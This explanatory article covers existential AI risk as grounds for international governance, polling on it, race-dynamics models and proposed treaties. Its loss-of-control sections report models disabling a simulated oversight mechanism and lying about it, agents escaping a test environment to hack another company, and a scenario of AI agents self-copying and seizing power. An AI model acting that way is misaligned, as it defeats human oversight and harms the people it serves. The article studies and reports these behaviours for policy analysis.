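# Existential risk from AI as a reason for international governance, and how the public weighs it against nearer-term harms

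## What are existential risk from AI and the nearer-term harms it is weighed against?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity could never recover. Since 2023, some scientists, company leaders and governments have given this risk as a reason for international governance, meaning the rules, standards, institutions and commitments on AI that states share. The public weighs it against nearer-term harms, which AI already causes or may well cause within a few years, such as false information, lost jobs, fraud, bias and loss of privacy. How people weigh the two depends a good deal on what each term covers and how pollsters ask about them.

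### Existential and catastrophic risk

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012). An existential risk threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential. Bostrom sorts risks by how many people and generations they affect and how severely they harm them, and existential risks rank highest on both scales. A collapse of civilisation with no recovery would count. Bostrom also includes a future in which humanity survives, perhaps a little better off than today, but permanently stops developing. The narrower sense given above excludes that case.

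A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that need not be permanent or total. To show how much this differs from an existential risk, Bostrom uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but he saw it between the two wars, because only the second would end human history. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, there could be at least 10^16 future lives of normal length. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would then save 100 million lives on average.

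The arithmetic assumes that a life that might begin in a million years counts as much as a life now under way, and one can reject that assumption. Anyone who gives possible future people less weight will see a much smaller gap between 99% and 100%, and will have less reason to put extinction ahead of other disasters.

Lawmakers have set the threshold for "catastrophic" far lower than the philosophers' examples suggest. California's Senate Bill 53 is a 2025 law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful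 human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. So a politician who speaks of catastrophic AI risk may mean an incident with a few dozen casualties or a much larger disaster.

### Loss of control and misuse

Experts generally worry that disaster could come from people losing control of a very powerful AI or using one as a weapon, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

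In a loss of control, AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, reserves the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Three conditions must be met. The systems need abilities such as hiding their actions from monitors, working alone for long stretches and copying themselves to other machines. They must also tend to use those abilities against people's wishes. And someone must deploy them with access to systems that give them wide influence, such as cloud computing or an energy grid.

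Researchers have produced small versions of the tendency in experiments. In one, they trained an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place. It had learned a goal that nobody had meant to teach it. In other laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done.

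Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, has described how this could go wrong on a large scale. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes his scenario, in which a swarm of AI agents working inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies, all more capable than people, take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and then overthrow the US government. The start of this scenario has a modest precedent. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

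Such a takeover need not kill everyone, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes a definition from Christiano's lectures in Toronto that is based on power rather than deaths. Under this definition, AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them would have no more success than one person fighting the US military. A footnote in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly describes outcomes ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity. These outcomes would still be existential if they lasted for ever.

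Experts disagree about how likely these outcomes are. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider even extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report concluded that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control, but it used evidence from before December 2025, and the systems have improved a great deal since. A review from October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, still finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, though it supports continued monitoring of the abilities that would make them possible.

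Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. In a common scenario, a small group with little laboratory training wants to start a pandemic. They use an AI model to learn the science, work out why their procedures keep failing and get advice suited to their situation. They then release a pathogen that spreads around the world before anyone has a vaccine.

Evidence supports parts of this scenario. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. Several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Other parts are less certain. The need for equipment, controlled materials and manual skill remains an obstacle. Early trials found that AI gave people little or no advantage over the internet alone, though a more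 recent one, which used harmless stand-in tasks and turned the safeguards off, found a substantial advantage. A pandemic of this kind could easily be catastrophic, but it would be existential only if it killed everyone or left survivors who could never recover.

### The nearer-term harms

Pollsters usually ask about some selection from the following list. The findings in it come from Bengio and colleagues.

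- False information and manipulation, including deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video). In experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing does.
- Job loss. Early evidence showed no effect on total employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.
- Scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images of real people. There are plenty of documented cases and few good figures on how common they are.
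- Bias, where an AI system treats some groups of people unfairly, for example in hiring.
- Loss of privacy, through surveillance or the use of personal data.
- Dependence on AI. Reliance on it may weaken critical thinking, and a small share of the tens of millions of people who use AI companions show signs of growing loneliness.

In the United States, the data centres that house AI have become a separate grievance. Fortune (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77% of respondents were worried about rising electricity rates and 64% did not think the rapid building of data centres was a good thing.

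The line between these harms and existential risk is blurred, and cyberattacks fall on both sides of it. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their attacks, and a questionnaire may well list hacking next to fraud. Yet an attack that cut off power and water across a country could kill thousands of people, and the Californian law includes cyberattacks by unsupervised AI in its definition of catastrophic risk. Dependence on AI also ranges from mild to severe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts passively ceding control as a form of loss of control, and describes AI systems slowly gathering economic, cultural and governmental influence, which would not require them to rebel.

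Timing does not separate existential risk from nearer-term harms either, because some of the people who build AI think extinction could come soon. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks thought that extinction or something about as bad could come in the next few years, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports. Paul Christiano's estimates are for even nearer dates. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate for a takeover. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that within a year, if nothing slows development, there is a superintelligence (an AI far better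 than the best humans at nearly all mental work) powerful enough to overthrow the government, whether or not it does so.

These estimates, which researchers call p(doom), are rough. As Axios points out, some people mean extinction by "doom" and others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, so two experts who both answer 10% may mean different outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field whose figure is 10% to 20%, calls such estimates "gut feeling".

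### The Statement on AI Risk

For a long time, few AI researchers talked about extinction. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal who took up the subject after 2012, told Canadian members of parliament that it had been taboo for most of the years since, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. According to the preamble, the statement was meant to make the subject easier to discuss and to let experts who took the danger seriously see how many others did.

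The Statement is a single 22-word sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no policy, date or probability, which no doubt made it easier for people to sign. In March of that year, the signers of a letter had asked for a six-month pause in AI development, but the executives of the major AI companies had not signed it.

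The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the statement's signatories. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, along with professors from Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia. Leaders of Meta did not sign. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, argued in the release that the risk would "require global action" and cited countries' past cooperation over nuclear war.

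Some commentators were immediately suspicious of the warning. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quotes the columnist Brian Merchant, who had already argued in March that doomsaying helps someone in Altman's position market a product, because a product that might end the world must be powerful. The tech writer Alex Kantrowitz wondered whether the campaign was connected to the executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had previously asked for rules and then gained a say when legislators wrote them. Other critics objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI does now.

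The charge of self-interest is fair to raise against the executives, but it explains much less about the academics, who were not selling chatbots, or about Hinton, who had left Google earlier that year to speak freely. A warning may also still be true even if a company profits from it.

The same dispute drew much more attention in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Many readers took Hubinger's public support for Coxon as "fear marketing" because Anthropic was weeks from a stock market launch that could value it at $2 trillion.

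### What a survey can measure

The 2023 press release also cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future, and later polls have found wide agreement with the Statement. Such results capture only part of what people think about a risk. A survey can measure belief (whether people think the risk is likely), worry (how much it troubles them), rank (where they place it among other risks), and salience (how much it is on their minds and affects their priorities or votes).

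Pollsters usually measure belief and worry with a stand-alone question, which covers one risk without comparing it to others. To measure rank, they need a forced-choice question, where people must choose between several risks or put them in order. Salience is the hardest to measure because any question that mentions AI makes respondents think about it. One way around this is to ask people to name the country's most important problem in their own words.

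One person can score high on the first measure and low on the last. For example, a voter might believe that AI could well wipe out humanity, and say so when a pollster asks. The voter worries about it now and then but can do nothing about it. Given a list of AI harms, the same voter ranks scams first, because a scammer used a fake voice on the phone to cheat a relative out of money. In the polling booth, the voter thinks about rent. These answers are consistent, because a person can believe in many dangers but rank only one of them first.

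A ranking also doesn't separate how likely a harm is from how bad it would be. Someone who ranks job loss above extinction may consider extinction far worse but remote, or may hardly have thought about it, and the ranking would be the same either way. Axios remarks that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten chance of disaster from a plane. That is true, but a passenger can refuse to board, and the public has not been offered that choice about AI.

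Survey results also depend on who answers. In a random sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, for example because the pollster draws home addresses by lot. An opt-in online panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for small rewards. The pollster selects among them to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education, and gives more weight to underrepresented groups. This is cheap and often works fairly well, but it cannot correct for differences that nobody measured, and people who join online panels may have seen more about AI than other people. Careless answers especially distort estimates of rare opinions. If 4% of a panel tick yes or no at random, a view that 2% of people really hold will appear to have almost 4% support.

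The margin of error measures how far chance in selecting the sample may have shifted a survey result. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gave some answer, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) at the usual 95% confidence level. With 1,000 people and a share of 50%, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 250 it is about 6. The difference between two separate surveys of 1,000 has a margin of more than 4 points, so a rise from 50% to 53% may be due to chance. The formula does not strictly apply to opt-in panels, whose members are not randomly selected, though pollsters often quote a margin for them. The margin also leaves out the effect of question wording, which can be much larger than 3 points on a subject as unfamiliar as extinction.

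## Why might a risk of extinction call for agreement between states?

A government can regulate the AI companies on its own territory. The argument for also making an agreement with other states is that no country can protect itself by regulating only its own companies. An AI system that escaped human control could harm people in every country, wherever it was developed, and a single developer could be enough to cause this. A country that slows its companies down also fears that a rival will overtake it.

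In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate how little a country would gain by pausing AI development alone. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the US and China paused, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

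*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the fear of falling behind as a formula in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By this measure, a country that pauses to work on safety becomes less secure as soon as its rival moves ahead, while the danger from uncontrolled AI is still in the future.

### Who bears the cost of racing

Suppose that racing on with AI development gains a country 1,000 units of value but raises the chance of a worldwide catastrophe, which would destroy 2,000,000 units, by 0.1 percentage points. The expected loss is 0.001 × 2,000,000 = 2,000 units, twice the gain, so the world would be better off if the country stopped. But the country bears only 4% of the loss, roughly the US share of the world's population. It weighs an expected loss of 80 units against its gain of 1,000 and continues. The other 1,920 units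 of expected loss fall on people in other countries, who cannot vote there.

If 25 such countries all race, each gains 1,000 units but bears 80 units of harm from its own racing and 80 from each of the other 24. The harm totals 2,000 units, which leaves each country 1,000 units worse off than if none had raced. No country can fix this by stopping alone, because it would give up 1,000 units to avoid 80 units of harm. Economists call this a collective-action problem. An agreement can solve it because each country gets the others' restraint in return for its own.

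The result depends heavily on the size of the risk. If racing adds less than 0.05 percentage points, the gain is larger than the world's expected loss and there is nothing for a treaty to correct. If it adds more than 1.25 points, the country's own share of the loss exceeds the 1,000 units it gains, so it has a selfish reason to stop. This is a little awkward for campaigners who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, since on their estimate self-interest should already be enough to stop a country from racing. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts this and argues that no country that understood the threat would have an incentive to rush ahead. A treaty is then needed mainly for governments that think the risk is smaller, or that do not trust others to see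 it.

Job loss is different because most of it happens in the country that automates. If automation gained a country 1,000 units and workers lost 2,000, with 90% of that loss falling on its own workers, the government would weigh a loss of 1,800 units against the gain. It would have a reason to act alone, through taxes, benefits or retraining. It might still do too little because employers have more influence than the people they lay off, but a treaty would not fix that.

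### When two rivals would both slow down

The example leaves out that the countries leading in AI also want to beat each other. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models this rivalry. Two countries choose between a careful and an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

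The table shows what a country can expect with the illustrative values A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2.

| The country | Its rival | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| is careful | is careful | 60 | 60 |
| races | is careful | 74 | 44 |
| is careful | races | 26 | −4 |
| races | races | 50 | 20 |

When the shared cost is 10, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both were careful. Verification alone would not end this prisoner's dilemma, because a country that could see its rival being careful would still want to race. An agreement would also need penalties.

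When the cost is 40, racing against a careful rival yields only 44, so each country prefers to be careful if it is sure the other will be. An agreement may then need only inspectors who can provide that assurance. Without them, both countries may well race, because once a rival is racing, the danger exists anyway and being careful only makes defeat more likely. Racing against a careful rival remains the better choice until the cost, c, exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 24 here.

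However, both governments have to see the danger. If one puts the harm at 10 and the other puts it at 40, the first will race whatever the other does, and the second, knowing this, will race too.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how high the risk must be before a mutual pause is better for a country than building superintelligence alone. Suppose a country that builds it alone gains W if the system stays under control and loses D if it does not, and the chance of failure is p. Building then beats a mutual pause only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, which means p must be below W/(W + D). If the loss is nine times as large as the gain, a stable agreement becomes possible once the risk exceeds 10%. If it is 99 times as large, the threshold falls to 1%. Several heads of AI companies have estimated the risk at 10% or more.

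A more elaborate model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, racing is the only stable outcome in the model if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, racing and pausing are both stable. Above that, each state would pause even if the other raced. If one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other uses the pause to catch up. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the model's derivations can be checked independently.

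In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern for two companies that can change speed at any time. Only racing is stable when risk is low, only restraint is stable when risk is high, and either can be stable in between. They think the results might also apply to the US and China. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that people who want the US to race usually assume superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that this assumption also makes a race more likely to end in a war between great powers.

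In each of the models, fear of catastrophe can make restraint rational. The models don't show whether the US and China are afraid enough to hold back, and political leaders may not calculate as states do. Roussel and colleagues point out that a US administration also has an election to win every four years.

### Proposed treaties

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The statement did not explain how a ban would work.

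Scher and colleagues published a full draft treaty the following month. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the US and China would form an Executive Council, and other countries would join later. A technical body would inspect data centres and track new AI chips. Countries would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored facilities. The treaty would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer.

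The proposed agreement would require developers to get approval to train a model with more than 10^22 arithmetic operations and would ban training with more than 10^24. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit for its R1 model, and by 2025 around 30 models had used more than ten times the limit. Parties could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved.

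Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, made the case for a treaty to a wider public in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) calls for the US to ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate a "trust but verify" agreement abroad. Members could use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone who tried to build it, but the article does not propose military strikes.

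In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. The two countries reach a deal in 2029, pause development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume five years later. Each country regulates its own companies while the others verify compliance. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if the deal collapses, the computing power that countries have added since signing is destroyed, so that nobody gains from having prepared to cheat. Each side might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or the US might build its data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where a rival could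 destroy them without starting a world war.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked for much less that month in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI research done by AI systems themselves, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signers he had spoken to wanted only the ability to pause later, not a pause now.

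Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports bills to ban superintelligence in both the US and the UK. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would punish violations of the US ban with up to 20 years in prison and make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

Critics mostly answer that a ban will not happen, or that only one side will keep it. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that the head of Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence, with about $53 billion of investment. This is a good argument against a unilateral ban, which few of the campaigners propose as more than a first step, but it is weaker against a mutual ban. Still, in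 *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI as of June 2026.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will is missing. MIRI replies that political will for a policy is often missing until it suddenly appears, for example after a near miss. MIRI also suggests smaller steps first, beginning with a joint US-Chinese promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then hotlines between officials and advance notice of large training runs.

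### Nuclear weapons and the climate as models

MIRI's draft draws heavily on arms control, which has limited nuclear arsenals even between rivals who deeply distrusted each other. Its rules on gathering chips in declared places follow START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, and its short-notice inspections follow the Chemical Weapons Convention. The comparison with nuclear weapons works best for industrial production. Nuclear weapons take rare materials and large plants, and Miotti points out that frontier AI also depends on a few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia designs most of those chips.

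Unlike a nuclear weapon, superintelligence may be dangerous as soon as someone builds it, before anyone decides to use it. Yudkowsky and Soares observe on their website that North Korea broke international law to get the bomb but has never used it, because a nuclear war has no winners. In that case, restraint could still prevent a catastrophe after a treaty had failed. If building the weapon were itself the catastrophe, a single violation would have been enough to cause it. Miotti credits non-proliferation with the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945, although fear of retaliation surely contributed too.

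*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) mathematically compares a nuclear standoff with the AGI race. In a nuclear standoff, the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive a first strike becomes. But in the AGI race, the size of the possible disaster doesn't affect a country's decision to deploy, because waiting doesn't make the world safer if its rival goes ahead anyway. This conclusion holds only while each country assumes the other will keep racing, which a verified agreement is supposed to change.

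Climate change fits the worked example better, because a country that burns coal keeps the benefit while most of the harm falls on others. Governments nevertheless agreed to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, and nearly all of them made pledges under the Paris Agreement. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a deal between two AI powers has an advantage over such treaties because cooperation is easier with few players and a large shared stake.

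Other differences make AI harder to govern by agreement than climate change. An agreement that covers 80% of carbon emissions still does a lot of good, because each tonne adds only a little to the damage, but one that covers 80% of AI developers might achieve nothing if one of the rest loses control of its system. AI could also give a state a decisive military advantage, which coal does not. And the climate has been warming measurably for decades, whereas governments would have to act to prevent extinction before they had seen any of the harm.

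### The objections

Many people think the probability of extinction is too uncertain to justify such drastic measures. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance is unacceptable, and that regulators of nuclear power take strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and millions of times less deadly. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, adds that delay also carries risks. These are reasonable replies to someone who wants certainty before acting, but they don't settle how much to give up. Engineers can estimate a reactor's failure rate from tests and past accidents, while the 10% figure for extinction comes from people's judgement. In the worked example, a treaty would be worth having at a risk of 0.1 points but not at 0.01, and nobody can measure the difference. Uncertainty is therefore a stronger argument for cheap preparations, such as research on inspection,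 than for an immediate halt.

Others believe that national law and liability are enough, because a company has reason to be careful if it may have to pay for the damage and a disaster would hurt its reputation. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue, so liability works much better for fraud or a faulty medical device.

*America First*, an essay on the July letter, argues that only the US can currently produce a frontier model, so it might be able to slow down without China's agreement. Gan's model gives this some support. A follower that is six months behind gets most of its progress by learning from the leader, so when the leader stops, the follower slows too. It then needs about 12 months to catch up, after which the leader can't stay stopped without falling behind. But in Gan's simulations, some domestic safety rules raise the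 total risk, because they slow the leader late in the race and let the follower catch up when AI is most dangerous.

National laws can also have effects abroad. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, calls for every country to license AI companies, hold their executives criminally liable and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. A country with a large market could influence foreign companies this way, but not a military laboratory with nothing to sell.

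Whether anyone could verify a treaty depends on how much advanced AI continues to need huge data centres. The summary of Plan A estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large facilities that countries could declare, and that verification equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new facility. Satellites can detect these buildings, but inspectors would have more trouble telling what the chips are doing. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that dangerous AI work can be hard to distinguish from harmless work. Algorithms also improve, so a dangerous model may one day need far fewer chips. Miotti thinks monitoring could become impossible within a few years and sees this as a reason to hurry.

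Inspectors must also catch a cheat early enough for the other side to respond. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their best models for a while, since a cheat can build a larger lead before anyone reacts. Gan adds that the time to respond shrinks during a pause if countries keep installing chips, because a cheat with more computing power advances faster. In Gan's example, where computing power doubles every six months, the response time falls from 12 months at the start to under 6 after two years, and cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last about 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would fail from the beginning. These numbers rest on assumed inputs, but the five-year pause in Plan A would need much better terms than those in the example. A cap on new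 chips would remove the cause of the shrinking response time, but at considerable economic cost.

The July letter revived the suspicion that warnings of extinction serve the companies that issue them. Regulatory capture occurs when rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* attributes this to legislators who know little about AI, turn to the leading companies for help, and so let them write the rules. According to The AI Daily Brief, Adam Thierer of that free-market think tank called it outrageous for the two leading American laboratories to seek worldwide limits on the whole industry.

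In a study of capture in AI regulation, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found that the most common justifications for it were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape and that the national interest is at stake. This suggests that companies usually gain more influence by resisting rules than by asking for them. A ban would also stop the leading companies from building the product on which they have staked their future. But it might protect them from competition, because under MIRI's draft people could keep using today's models, while a newcomer could not legally train one at the same scale. A negotiator who took the capture objection seriously would have to address this, perhaps by regulating what the established companies may charge.

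The fear of concentrated power is harder to answer, because two governments, the United States and China, would run the Executive Council in MIRI's draft treaty, decide which research was too dangerous and review the use of force against other countries. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would create some openings for authoritarianism, but they expect less authoritarianism than on the current path, where whoever wins the AI race could gain far more power. The draft also protects whistleblowers and lets a country withdraw with 12 months' notice. A country outside the council would still have to trust the two governments with decisions that affect its economy, and it has little reason to do so unless it shares their view of the danger.

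Nearer-term harms cross borders too. A gang in one country can use a cloned voice to rob pensioners in another, and a government that taxes automation may lose business to one that does not. *AI and the falling sky* (2024), an article in a medical ethics journal, argues that talk of existential risk pushes these harms aside and that ethicists should consider both together. The logic of the worked example applies to any harm that a country exports, so extinction is not the only reason for joint rules. But an agreement on superintelligence needs wider participation, because one refusal could defeat it. Thirty countries that cooperate against fraud can protect many of their citizens even if others refuse. Scher and colleagues hope that people worried about mass unemployment or misuse will support a halt for their own reasons. Some may, but a halt to new models would do little about scams, because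 the models criminals already have are good enough to carry them out.

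## What reasons have governments given for cooperating on AI?

In their main international texts on AI since 2023, governments have not cited extinction as a reason to cooperate. The closest they have come is a warning of "catastrophic" harm in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. They cite human rights and economic development much more regularly. Loss of control appeared in the summit texts of 2023 and 2024, was absent from those of 2025 and early 2026, and returned in autumn 2026 after AI agents broke out of a test.

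### From the extinction warning to Bletchley and Seoul

Leaders were bolder about existential risk in speeches. On 12 June 2023, two weeks after the Center for AI Safety released its Statement on AI Risk, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told journalists that experts had declared AI an existential threat comparable to nuclear war, and that the world had to take them seriously. He was there to present a policy paper on false information online. In July he told the Security Council that AI's own creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the Statement to the European Parliament in September. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted it a week before he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, but he added that people need not lose sleep over the risk yet.

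The summit's declaration was more guarded. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It opens with prosperity, development and human rights. The third paragraph covers risks in daily life and lists fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content among the issues that need attention. Frontier AI does not appear until the fourth paragraph, where the governments warn of deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

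The declaration mentions human rights three times and catastrophe once, though this doesn't mean the governments thought frontier risks less important. They called it necessary and urgent to address everyday harms, and "especially urgent" to understand frontier risks and how to address them. It was reasonable in 2023 to address the first and study the second, because biased hiring software was already in existence and no model could escape its developers.

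The governments argued in a single sentence of the declaration that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature", so countries can best address them through cooperation. This reasoning applies as much to a biased algorithm sold abroad as to a system that escapes human control. The governments did not mention the collective-action problem between rival countries or ask one another for restraint. They promised to share evidence, develop their own policies and meet again, and they commissioned the series of scientific assessments that includes the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues.

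At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU gave the most concrete official account of what might go wrong. They described two main examples of severe risk. In one, a model gives meaningful help to a non-state group that wants chemical or biological weapons. In the other, a model evades human oversight by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and changing itself without permission.

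At the same summit, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model it could not keep below them. No government had made a similar conditional promise to stop, but the commitments were voluntary and the companies could set the thresholds themselves.

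### Rights and development

Other international bodies started from different concerns. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries that join must protect equality and privacy when they or companies use AI, preserve people's ability to form opinions freely, and provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated. The misuse it mentions is repression, such as unlawful surveillance and censorship.

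The treaty has some bearing on extinction, because an AI that killed people would violate their right to life. But it exempts the areas where that risk is most likely to arise. It doesn't cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless a test could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It has been harder to assume that anyone can identify such tests in advance since OpenAI's agents got out of a test and into another company's systems in 2026.

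Governments in the UN General Assembly put development first. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by the United States, on using "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It lists the harms that badly designed or malicious AI could do: wider gaps between rich and poor countries, entrenched inequality and bias, damage to reliable information, weaker protection of human rights, accidents, and new threats from malicious actors. In July the Assembly adopted a second resolution, proposed by China, on capacity-building, or helping poorer countries acquire the skills, computers and institutions they need to use AI. Both resolutions passed without a vote and excluded military AI.

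In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of promises about digital technology that includes a chapter on governing AI for the benefit of humanity. They recognised that new technologies create risks for humanity, some of them not yet fully known, and called for human oversight that serves development and human rights. This wording could cover extinction but doesn't mention it. The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, which opens with a reference to "catastrophic and existential risks". That sentence describes the state of the world in general and doesn't connect these risks with AI.

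### Paris and New Delhi

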